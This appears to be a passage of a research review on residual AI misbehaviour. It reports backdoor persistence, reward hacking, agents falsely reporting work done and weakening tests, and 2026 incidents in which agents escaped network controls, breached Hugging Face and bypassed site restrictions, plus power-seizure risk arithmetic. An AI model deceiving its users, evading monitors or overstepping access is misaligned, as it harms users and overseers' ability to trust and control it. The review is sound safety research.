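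In one version of the experiment, half of the requests contained the trigger. At every model size, 128 to 256 examples were enough to reach the target, which was for the backdoor to fire on at most 10% of prompts with the trigger. In the other version, none of the requests contained the trigger, as if the trainer didn't know what to look for. After 4,096 examples, only the model with 3 billion weights had reached the target. In the two largest models, the backdoor still fired on most prompts with the trigger.

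This is probably because a model with the backdoor already answers ordinary requests normally, so training on these examples has almost nothing to correct. As in the proofs about finite data, models with and without the backdoor fit the examples equally well.

Canale made the backdoor unusually hard to reach by storing it in a small separate set of weights and freezing them, so later training could counteract the backdoor but not edit it. He used only one trigger, and he doesn't take the result as evidence that hidden faults become harder to remove as models grow. An earlier experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues, found that backdoors in the largest models were the most persistent through safety training, and that training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour could teach a model to hide its trigger.

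Training sometimes reduces faults that it doesn't target. When Canale trained models to stop giving false answers to factual questions, their rate of risky answers to questions about power and survival fell by 16 percentage points on average. Training on the questions about power and survival lowered the rate of false answers by 14 points. Training against sycophancy barely changed either rate. Faults that appear in response to many ordinary prompts may therefore be easier to remove by accident than a fault that depends on a password.

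### Effort and model size

If removing a fault takes more and more effort as models grow, a rate that developers can reach today may become unaffordable later. Canale writes the cost of bringing a fault below a fixed target as

$$B=aN^{\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the model and $a$ is a constant. He measures cost in computation and compares it with a budget that grows in proportion to the model. If $\alpha$ is below 1, correction takes a shrinking share of that budget, and if $\alpha$ is above 1, it takes a growing share.

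| Fault | Estimated $\alpha$ | Range | Cost for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.9 times |
| Risky answers about power and survival | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 3 times |
| Spam classifiers that an attacker can fool | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | 4 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.52 to 1.15 | 7 times |
| Backdoor with a known trigger | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | 10 times |

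The first three faults took relatively less effort to correct in larger models. The ranges for the other two are too wide to tell. Canale couldn't estimate an exponent for the backdoor with an unknown trigger, since most of those runs never reached the target. The row on spam classifiers comes from his reanalysis of Howe and colleagues' published data. The figure for sycophancy includes two runs that he added after seeing an odd result at the largest size, and was 0.89 without them.

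A fault can become more common as models get larger and still take fairly little effort to correct. Before any correction, the smallest model agreed with the user's stated view 61% of the time and the largest 96% of the time, yet the estimated effort needed to correct this sycophancy grew no faster than model size.

Canale adds several caveats. Larger models started closer to the target for false answers. When he instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent was 0.57, compared with 0.09 for the original target measured in the same way. The exponents also tended to rise when he left out the smallest models. For risky answers, the exponent was 0.71 when he included only models with at least 3 billion weights. Near the top of the range, where the largest model had 72 billion weights, the training needed may have been growing as fast as model size. Most of the tests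 offered a choice of two answers, so some of the training may have taught the models the format. His measurements also leave out the work of finding the fault. Canale makes no claim about the most advanced assistants.

The targets were also modest, such as 10% for false answers and 5% for risky ones. The claim that some tendency to misbehave must remain depends more on how much harder the target becomes to reach as it falls from 10% to one in a million, and the exponents don't measure that.

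### Training that creates a new fault

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then expressed a willingness to harm people in answers to unrelated questions, which they called *emergent misalignment*. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both copies to complete 240 neutral sentence openings. Given an opening about being betrayed by someone the speaker had trusted, the copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

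The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights, showed it in both training runs. Three more showed it in one run. Larger models tended to show a stronger effect, with a correlation of 0.67 across all the models. Canale found that some visible faults became relatively easier to correct in larger models, but this fault was more likely to appear in them.

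Schreiber and Goldstein also tested *checkpoints*, which are copies of each model saved during training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment. Its answers to unrelated questions became much worse after that. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping early while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. In the other two, stopping early would have kept 75% and 87% of the skill.

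Stopping early worked less well when the training data were closer to the behaviour being measured. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models tested more misaligned. The misalignment appeared after the models had learned an average of 39% of the task, and no model could keep 90% of the skill without becoming more misaligned. GPT-4o's checkpoints weren't available, so Schreiber and Goldstein made each training step much smaller instead. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept almost all of the skill.

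A checkpoint counted as safe if its answers were not significantly worse than those of the copy trained on secure code. With 720 completions per model, a checkpoint that gave one violent answer in 1,000 would probably pass. One early-stopped model, Qwen3-235B, looked less safe under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. It behaved much like the fully trained model, whereas the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as badly as its copy trained on secure code. Stopping Qwen3-235B early may have left the tendency in place and only made it harder to see.

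Developers might do better to catch harmful data before training begins. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a system that predicts which faults a dataset will cause in a given model. On a balanced set of cases, it was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing flagged examples from real training data usually improved the models' answers to multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open conversations was unclear.

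### Training that strengthens an old fault

Some methods reduce one fault and make another worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studied methods that train a model to agree with itself. The model supplies its own training data, so nobody has to label the answers. One method uses pairs of prompts, such as a plain request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the same request with the user's wrong guess of 14 added. This method trains the model until its internal activity on the second prompt resembles its activity on the first.

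Africa and Mani deliberately gave open models one of four faults and then applied seven such methods. The method that matches internal activity had very different effects on the four:

| Fault | Runs in which the fault became less common | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 20 of 20 | −55 |
| Emergent misalignment | 19 of 20 | −17 |
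| Reliance on an irrelevant cue | 6 of 20 | +10 |
| Sycophancy | 2 of 20 | +19 |

They suggest that consistency training tends to suppress faults that vary from prompt to prompt and to strengthen those that stay the same. Models that hacked rewards did so in many ways, such as repeating one question to inflate a count or guessing at the test cases. The sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement. Even their answers to the plain prompts were often sycophantic, so training on those answers reinforced the sycophancy.

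This explanation is incomplete. When Africa and Mani trained models on their own most likely answers, without trying to make them consistent, reward hacking still fell in 70% of runs and sycophancy hardly changed. Much of the improvement may therefore come from training on text the model wrote itself. In a separate comparison of two versions of Llama, consistency training made the base model much more sycophantic but had almost no net effect on the post-trained version. Africa and Mani didn't test a model that schemes against its developers, but they expect scheming to be a stable fault, like sycophancy.

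If they are right, the misbehaviour left after training tends to be more stable than the misbehaviour removed. A developer who sees the total fall by 90% may be left mainly with the most stable tenth, and repeating the same method could then do little good or even some harm.

### Learning to please the grader

A model can also learn to behave well because it expects to be graded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's output. A model that follows its grader acts the same as one that follows its developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

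To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents with opposite messages. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The models were checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, taken from a run without safety training:

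| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed would earn reward. Across 14 coding tests, its tendency to side with the grader rose on average during training, though not equally in every test. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

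This tendency may be hard to remove because penalties may teach a reward-seeking model only where to expect them, much as Baum and colleagues argued from theory. Højmark and colleagues add that training on more kinds of situation doesn't necessarily help, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader wants still earns full reward.

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, in which a model hides what it is doing from the people it works for. Such actions fell by a large factor but not to zero, which is some evidence that models keep a tendency to misbehave after training. Højmark and colleagues report that this training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

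More varied training could make the problem worse. Suppose a model trains in 100 different settings. A habit that helps in only one of them earns reward in 1% of runs, while working out what the grader rewards may earn reward in all of them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many settings, such as seeking reward.

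The experiment shows that a standard way of making models more capable can also make them reward-seeking, and that a standard way of correcting them may miss this. The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show how reward-seeking any released model is.

### Random and systematic failures

The best remedy for a remaining fault depends on whether it is random or systematic. Suppose one model gives a wrong answer on 10% of runs, at random, and another always gives the same wrong answer on 10% of questions. Asking each model five times and taking the majority answer cuts the first model's error rate to about 0.9% but leaves the second's at 10%. Repetition may be impractical for a model that acts in the world, even when its errors are random, because the first action may be irreversible.

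One way to measure this difference is to split error into bias (systematic) and variance (random), as Hägele and colleagues did. Their most robust finding was that the random share of error, which they call *error incoherence*, grew with longer reasoning and more actions. This share can rise even as the model improves. If systematic error falls from 0.10 to 0.01 and random error falls from 0.10 to 0.05, incoherence rises from 50% to 83%, although total error falls by 70%.

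Hägele and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained small models to imitate a procedure that approaches a goal step by step. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned the right goal faster than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They still expect systematic errors from rewarding the wrong thing, so they think reward hacking deserves relatively more attention.

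Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, objects that the study measures whether a model's answers are consistent relative to a benchmark, not whether they continue to match reality. A model could drift steadily away from the truth while giving consistent answers and passing its usual checks. Kinne, who founded a company around a method for detecting such drift, argues that the study is therefore a poor basis for regulation.

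Steady drift would show up as bias wherever researchers have a correct answer to compare it with. If a model overestimates every house price by 10%, researchers can easily measure the bias once the houses sell. The objection is much stronger where no such answer exists, as with open-ended work or a hidden goal, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that limit. Measured bias is also an average, so it can miss a systematic fault that is rare. A backdoor that fires whenever its trigger appears would add almost nothing to the measured bias if the trigger appeared in only one prompt in a million. The finding that most error on long tasks is random is therefore weak evidence against faults like Canale's.

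### Where the reductions stop

If models must keep some tendency to misbehave, the rate of misbehaviour would be expected to level off above zero. Anthropic's recent models are a possible example. In tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2. The first drop was more than tenfold, while the second was small enough that it may be due to chance. But these are three different models, not one model at three stages of correction, and two similar figures are too few to establish a limit. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, so its rate in real use could be different.

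The experiments with automated researchers are more informative because they tried hundreds of methods on the same model. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues compared the best results under different restrictions on the training method:

| Permitted training | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Imitating example answers from public datasets | 6.0% |
| Imitating example answers from any permitted source | 4.5% |
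| The same, plus a comparison with a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

Sycophancy in this model barely fell in the first two rows, but a change of method then removed several times as much of it. Each row comes from a single run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the large differences suggest that the method had limited the early reductions. These were short training runs on a model with only 2 billion weights, and even the best result left almost three quarters of the gap.

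Longer searches levelled off too. Twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a model with 72 billion weights. They found their best method 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 attempts beat it. In a separate experiment, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version's alignment score in audits reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

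The requirement that the model remain useful partly limits what such searches can achieve. In the week-long runs, the agents found larger reductions, but only with methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests, which the rules didn't allow. The same trade-off appeared when teams worked on a single test of resistance to harmful requests. On two of these tests, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for excessive refusals closed 80% and 95% of the gap, while the methods they accepted closed 29% and 43%. A developer who will accept a less helpful model can reach a lower rate of harm, so anyone making a claim about the lowest achievable rate has to state how useful the model must remain.

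These experiments show how far present methods can reduce misbehaviour, but they don't establish a floor below which it can't fall. The remaining rates changed when researchers changed the method, the data or the amount of refusal they would accept. A rate that stayed the same through all such changes would be evidence for a floor, but nobody has reported one. The experiments can't rule out a very low floor either, because researchers mostly measured misbehaviour in whole percentages, far above the one in a million or one in a billion that some uses require. Canale's blind training came closest to a real barrier, since thousands more examples of the same kind did little at most model sizes. But a few hundred examples were enough once he included the trigger, so the obstacle was finding the fault.

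## Failures recorded in systems in use

Experiments measure misbehaviour on tasks that researchers chose. When people use AI agents for their own work, the software can record each session. By the second half of 2026, researchers had enough of these records to estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

### Rates in real coding sessions

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 coding-agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. Zhang looked for two behaviours. *Overselling success* means making overconfident, misleading or false statements about the work, such as declaring an unfinished task done. *Monitor evasion* means weakening tests or review without the user's permission.

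In one session, an agent had to update a set of tests. It failed to convert one and deleted it. The agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but in its report to the user it put a tick beside "Integration Tests Converted". This was deviance rather than an honest mistake, because the agent had the information it needed to report accurately.

A language model judged each transcript using a written rubric. It recorded whether the behaviour occurred, whether the decision was a close call and whether the case was severe. A severe case had to be flagrant (blatant and persistent, or with signs of malicious intent) or consequential, such as a destructive action that is hard to reverse. Claude Fable drafted the rubrics from descriptions and examples, and the researchers reviewed them and rewrote parts by hand. The severe cases made up these shares of sessions:

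| Behaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The study's headline figure of around 2% for each behaviour therefore applies only to SWE-chat. Across both sets of sessions, each rate is about 1.1%. The rate of monitor evasion in Transluce's 3,671 sessions rounds to 0.0%, so there was at most one case. That puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 0.13%, less than a tenth of the SWE-chat rate.

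The study doesn't show what caused this gap, since the users, tasks and models may all have differed. Zhang warns against comparing models for a similar reason, because each model worked on a different, non-random part of the data. But the gap confirms that a propensity depends on conditions. A company whose programmers run 10,000 sessions a day would have about 190 severe cases of monitor evasion daily at the SWE-chat rate, and about 13 at Transluce's upper limit.

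These rates avoid most of the problem of evaluation awareness because the agents were doing real work. But the judge may have missed some severe cases, since the researchers designed the rubrics to avoid false alarms about them. A judge that reads only the transcript also can't detect a false claim if nothing in the transcript contradicts it, or damage that appears weeks later.

False alarms could instead make the figures too high. If the judge wrongly marked one harmless session in 200 as severe, about a quarter of the SWE-chat cases of monitor evasion would be false. But the same judge found at most one such case in Transluce's 3,671 sessions, so its false alarms must be much rarer than one in 200, unless the SWE-chat sessions were harder to judge.

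The "severe" label also covers very different amounts of harm. A blatant lie about a small script and the deletion of a customer database each count as one case.

### Falling rates and rising harm

Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke (2026), in *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, estimated the dollar cost of agents' mistakes across 25,400 coding sessions at Apollo Research. The costliest 10% of sessions accounted for 57% of the total, and the costliest 1% for 20%. On average, a session in the costliest 1% cost about 42 times as much as one in the cheapest 90%.

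These figures cover mistakes in general, so they show how harm is distributed but not how much of it comes from deviance. They also come from a single organisation, whose agents could damage only what they had access to. A failure that occurs once in a million sessions would have had a 97% chance of not appearing.

Scheurer and colleagues use the data to argue that the total harm from models can grow even if they misbehave less often, because tests and training mostly target common failures that do little damage. Recent system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, report such a decline in misbehavior.

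Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a year. A common failure wastes \$20 of a programmer's time, and a rare one destroys customer records at a cost of \$100,000. After the first year, the company switches to a better-trained model:

| Year | Common failures | Rare failures | Sessions with a failure | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 1 | 1.0% | \$300,000 |
| Second, same access | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | \$120,000 |
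| Second, wider access | 1,000 | 4 | 0.1% | \$420,000 |

The failure rate falls by 90% in both versions of the second year. If the rare failure stays as rare as before, the total cost falls by only 60%. The cost rises if the company, encouraged by the good record, gives its agents access to more databases and the rare failure becomes four times as frequent. Harm can therefore rise while the failure rate falls, but only if severe failures become more common or more damaging, or if people use the agents much more.

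Ordinary testing would probably miss the change. A test of 10,000 sessions would clearly show the drop in common failures, but even with wider access, it would have only a 4% chance of including a serious failure.

The Alignment Research Center points out that training can also leave rare and very harmful events uncontrolled, because developers usually train models for good average performance. If training deducts one point for every failure, however much damage it does, the rare failures in the last row of the table account for 0.4% of the lost points and 95% of the damage. Developers could make the deduction proportional to the damage, but a rare failure would still occur only once in 250,000 training sessions unless they deliberately staged more.

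### Two forecasts from the same sessions

How bad the worst failure will be depends on how quickly sessions become rarer as their cost rises. If costs followed an exponential distribution, sessions would become rarer very quickly, and the costliest 10% would account for 33% of the total cost and the costliest 1% for 6%. The actual shares were 57% and 20%, and Scheurer and colleagues found that an exponential distribution fit their data much worse than either of two alternatives.

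One is the *Pareto distribution*, which is heavy-tailed. Whenever the cost threshold rises tenfold, the number of sessions above it always falls by the same factor. The other, a *cutoff Pareto*, follows the same pattern up to a certain cost, beyond which higher costs quickly become very unlikely.

Two invented curves show why the data may not settle which is right. For costs above one dollar, suppose the chance that a session costs more than $x$ dollars is

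$$x^{-1.5}\qquad\text{or}\qquad x^{-1.5}\,e^{-x/1000}.$$

In 25,400 sessions, the first curve predicts 25 that cost more than \$100 and the second predicts 23, a difference that chance could easily produce. The typical cost of the worst session, meaning the cost that one session is expected to exceed, is:

| Number of sessions | Pareto | Cutoff Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 25,400 | \$860 | \$590 |
| 254 million | \$400,000 | \$6,200 |

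The two curves nearly match for the sessions already recorded but differ about 65-fold for later ones. The curves that Scheurer and colleagues fitted to the real data diverge in the same way. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the most expensive one would typically cost about \$10,000 under the cutoff Pareto and about \$760,000 under the Pareto. A company that runs 10,000 sessions a day would take 70 years to run that many, but a thousand such companies would take less than a month.

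Both forecasts extend the data by a factor of 10,000, whereas Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts of rare failures across a factor of at most 1,000. Zhou also found that small samples give unstable estimates of tail heaviness, which is a further reason for caution.

Knowing what an agent could damage may help more than further curve-fitting. One reply to *What's Hard About Long Tails?* gives the example of an insurance company, whose losses can't exceed the value of everything it insures. That value might be \$10 billion, so the tail ends there. A coding agent's access sets the corresponding limit. An agent with the passwords to a company's live systems can do far more damage than one confined to a copy of a single project, which can destroy only that copy. A forecast fitted while agents had narrow access would be too low after somebody widened that access, even if the cutoff Pareto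 had described the old sessions perfectly.

### The incidents of 2026

The most serious failures on record came from agents in their developers' own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. According to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

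AI systems ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Inside OpenAI, the systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool that monitored the systems themselves.

OpenAI concluded that the attack was an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. It had at first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, but in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* it later attributed the attack to models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Constantin reports that the company's investigation also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, and that staff had seen warning signs in May and June but had not stopped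 the work. At least part of the cause was therefore a flaw in the specification, which developers can correct once they know about it.

Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and reasoning in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarises their findings in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). About 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many put their own tasks aside, often purely to help the others. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer based on METR's data, at least 20 agents questioned whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating, and three considered warning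 a human. METR found no evidence that any agent tried to warn one.

OpenAI's explanation doesn't fully account for an agent dropping its own test to help with another agent's, because that agent is doing more than trying to pass. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the company's report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning, so readers can't check its account of their motives.

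The participation rate in the attack depends heavily on which agents are counted. Of the agents that found the message board, 58% joined the attack. Of the 533 that were active on the board during the attack, more than 90% joined. Only a small fraction of all the agents OpenAI was testing at the time took part, because most never found the board. The agents also recruited and pressured one another, so the attack was closer to a single failure that spread than to 700 independent ones. Calculations that treat sessions as independent, including the rule of three, would badly underestimate the chance of such an event.

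OpenAI states that its product safeguards would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If so, the attack is strong evidence about what the models tend to do without those safeguards, but weak evidence about how often customers will encounter similar behaviour.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a series of less severe cases, some involving federal, state and local government websites. Claude ran commands by exploiting basic software flaws, submitted forms it should not have submitted, and bypassed restrictions to reach public data, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department, identified as Philadelphia's in 24matins' *Anthropic découvre que ses agents IA ont agi sur de vrais sites administratifs* (2026), that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description in a homicide case. Cross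 (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that other agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department after their practice websites failed to load.

Some of these cases may have been honest mistakes. An agent that mistook the State Department's website for the practice version was trying to do its task, and whether it should have known better depends on what it could see. Bypassing an access restriction is harder to excuse. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the cases came from tests and internal use, and that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access during internal evaluations.

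*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to collaborate on their tasks and impersonated its administrator. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents running in another company's evaluation probed the research group's website and impersonated its staff. They did not reach private data. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) discusses an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes by late September.

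Such lists count the failures that somebody noticed but not the tasks on which a failure could have occurred, so they don't give a failure rate. For example, 20,000 confirmed failures would be one in 5,000 if agents had performed 100 million tasks, and one in five million if they had performed 100 billion. A list can also grow because people use agents more or search old records more carefully, even if the models have improved. OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki incident for many months before it became public in September.

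The incidents show that the models involved had some tendency to misbehave, and that the rate was above zero under the conditions of those tests. They also show how severe a failure can be, which a study of ordinary coding sessions can't. They aren't evidence that some rate of failure is unavoidable, since a list of failures doesn't show how much the rate could fall with better training or narrower access.

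### Driverless cars

The failure rate of Waymo's driverless taxis, which are learned systems, can be measured well because the cars do one kind of task, every trip has a known length, and human drivers provide a standard of comparison. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) notes that by June 2026 the cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers on the same roads.

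Skorburg attributes this partly to the order in which the company worked. It began with safety drivers in a marked-off part of suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather was predictable. The cars were reliable enough to drive there, and the data they collected let them handle harder conditions later. By contrast, developers released agents based on language models when the agents had very broad abilities but much lower reliability.

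A good average over 270 million miles can include poor performance in unusual situations, such as unfamiliar road layouts, if they make up a tiny share of the miles. Cars with identical software may all misread the same layout, whereas if one human driver misreads it, the next may well read it correctly. Even if a kind of crash had never happened in that distance, the rule of three would only put its rate below about one in 90 million miles.

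Waymo's record counts against a strong version of the floor claim, that learned systems must remain less reliable than the people they replace. It is weaker evidence about deviance, because most crashes are mistakes and a car has few opportunities to deceive anyone. Driving is also a narrow task, which makes it easier to limit where the system operates. Waymo could keep its first cars in an area that suited them, but there is no comparable map of where a general-purpose agent fails.

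### Catastrophe from models that rarely misbehave

If a few rare failures cause most of the harm, they might also cause most of the risk of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Rohan Subramani put this question to other researchers in an exchange published as *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (2026). He proposed three claims:

1. On the vast majority of the inputs they meet in practice, current AIs try to do a reasonable balance of what their developers and users intend.
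2. This will remain true up to the first superintelligent systems.
3. Even if it always remains true, misalignment has more than a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because of what AIs do on the remaining inputs.

Subramani put the probability of the first claim at about 90%, and of the second at about 80% if the first is true, or about 72% for both. He believed the third, but saw a 20% chance that he would change his mind within six months. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had expressed a similar combination of views a year earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

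Arithmetic shows how the third claim could be true. Suppose a model tries to seize power on one input in ten billion. With a billion uses a day, it would try about once every ten days. If each attempt has one chance in 10,000 of succeeding, the risk of a success is about 0.4% a year, and the cumulative risk passes 10% after 29 years. If each attempt were ten times as likely to succeed, the cumulative risk would reach 10% in about three years.

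But a model that makes such attempts only on unusual inputs can't choose when to make them, so most would come from an agent with little access, in the middle of an unrelated job. A model that always had the same goal could behave well for years while waiting for its best opportunity, which might make a single attempt far more dangerous.

Owen Cotton-Barratt rejected the third claim. He thought that most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have large-scale unintended goals, but that AIs with rare but severe misalignment make this outcome significantly more likely. For example, a mostly well-behaved model might sabotage one piece of safety research, and its successor might then end up with a harmful goal that nobody detects. He reasoned that rare misalignment would account for most of the risk only if it more than doubled the total. If it raised the risk from 4% to 7%, it would account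 for three of the seven points. He guessed, without much confidence, that it less than doubled the risk.

Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether the first claim would also be true of human slaves. Enslaved people may do what their owners intend nearly every day because refusal brings punishment, but that is not evidence that they share their owners' aims. Similarly, a model that "rarely" misbehaves may rarely have a harmful goal, or it may always have one and rarely get a good chance to act on it.

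The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit neither description neatly. Only a small share of the agents under test took part, but nearly all of those active on the message board during the attack did. Their training had rewarded similar behaviour, so a hidden long-term goal isn't needed to explain the attack. To tell whether misbehaviour is rare because few models have a goal that leads to it or because they seldom get the chance, researchers would need to know how often models misbehave when they have a real opportunity. But the studies of coding sessions report misbehaviour as a share of all sessions, including those that offered no opportunity.

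## The record of other hazardous technologies

Nuclear plants and airliners have much longer records than AI agents, and researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether their accidents are unavoidable. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems with two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can take over a sick lecturer's class, or the class can wait. A nuclear plant has both properties, so faults that would be harmless alone can combine into what Perrow called a *normal accident*. Such accidents are normal in the sense that they follow from the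 system's structure, though Perrow called them "infrequent, but far from rare".

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Without that water, the generators could not carry away enough of the reactor's heat, so its cooling water grew hotter and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let steam out, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds, as its designers intended. The fuel still gave off about 6% of its earlier heat and needed cooling. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

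A light in the control room appeared to indicate that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The plant had installed the light after an earlier failure of the same valve.

At Three Mile Island, no instrument measured the water level around the reactor's core. The operators judged it from the level in a connected tank, which was rising because steam in the reactor was pushing water into the tank, and they concluded that the system held too much water. Emergency pumps had started automatically, but the operators cut back the flow because they had been trained not to fill the tank completely. Later they turned off the main cooling pumps, which were shaking because steam had mixed with the water. The top of the core was soon above the water, and part of the core melted. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the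 Three Mile Island Accident*, the accident was the worst in the history of American commercial nuclear power, but people nearby received an average extra radiation dose of only about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

Perrow argued that the operators' decisions made sense given what their instruments showed. They also had little time, since this design's steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in others. He thought better equipment and training help but can't eliminate such accidents, partly because safety features add complexity of their own. The misleading light is one example. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes another. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core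 melted.

But an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had seen the Three Mile Island accident coming. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency flow. The engineer wrote a memo urging the company to warn other plants, but his colleagues passed it around and the warning went out only after the accident. Perrow replies that warnings stand out only in hindsight, since American plants were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events a year. The volume of reports explains how the memo got lost, but it doesn't show that nobody could build a better way of sorting them.

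### Organisations with few accidents

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, including American air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. They called these *high-reliability organisations*. They attributed the good records to shared priorities, constant learning from near misses, backup staff and equipment, and a culture that let people on the spot act on a problem. On a carrier, even a junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations.

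Dulac and colleagues criticise both schools. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and hadn't. That is a low bar, because at a rate of one fatal crash in 50,000 flights, the world's airlines would have had more than 770 fatal crashes in 2025. Dulac and colleagues also argue that the organisations in these studies weren't tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay its landings. These organisations' good safety records are therefore consistent with Perrow's theory.

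Some critics of Perrow object that he considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups. Engineers can also remove a hazardous material, simplify a design, loosen its coupling, or limit the harm from accidents they failed to predict. A ship's designers, for example, can provide lifeboats without listing every possible cause of sinking.
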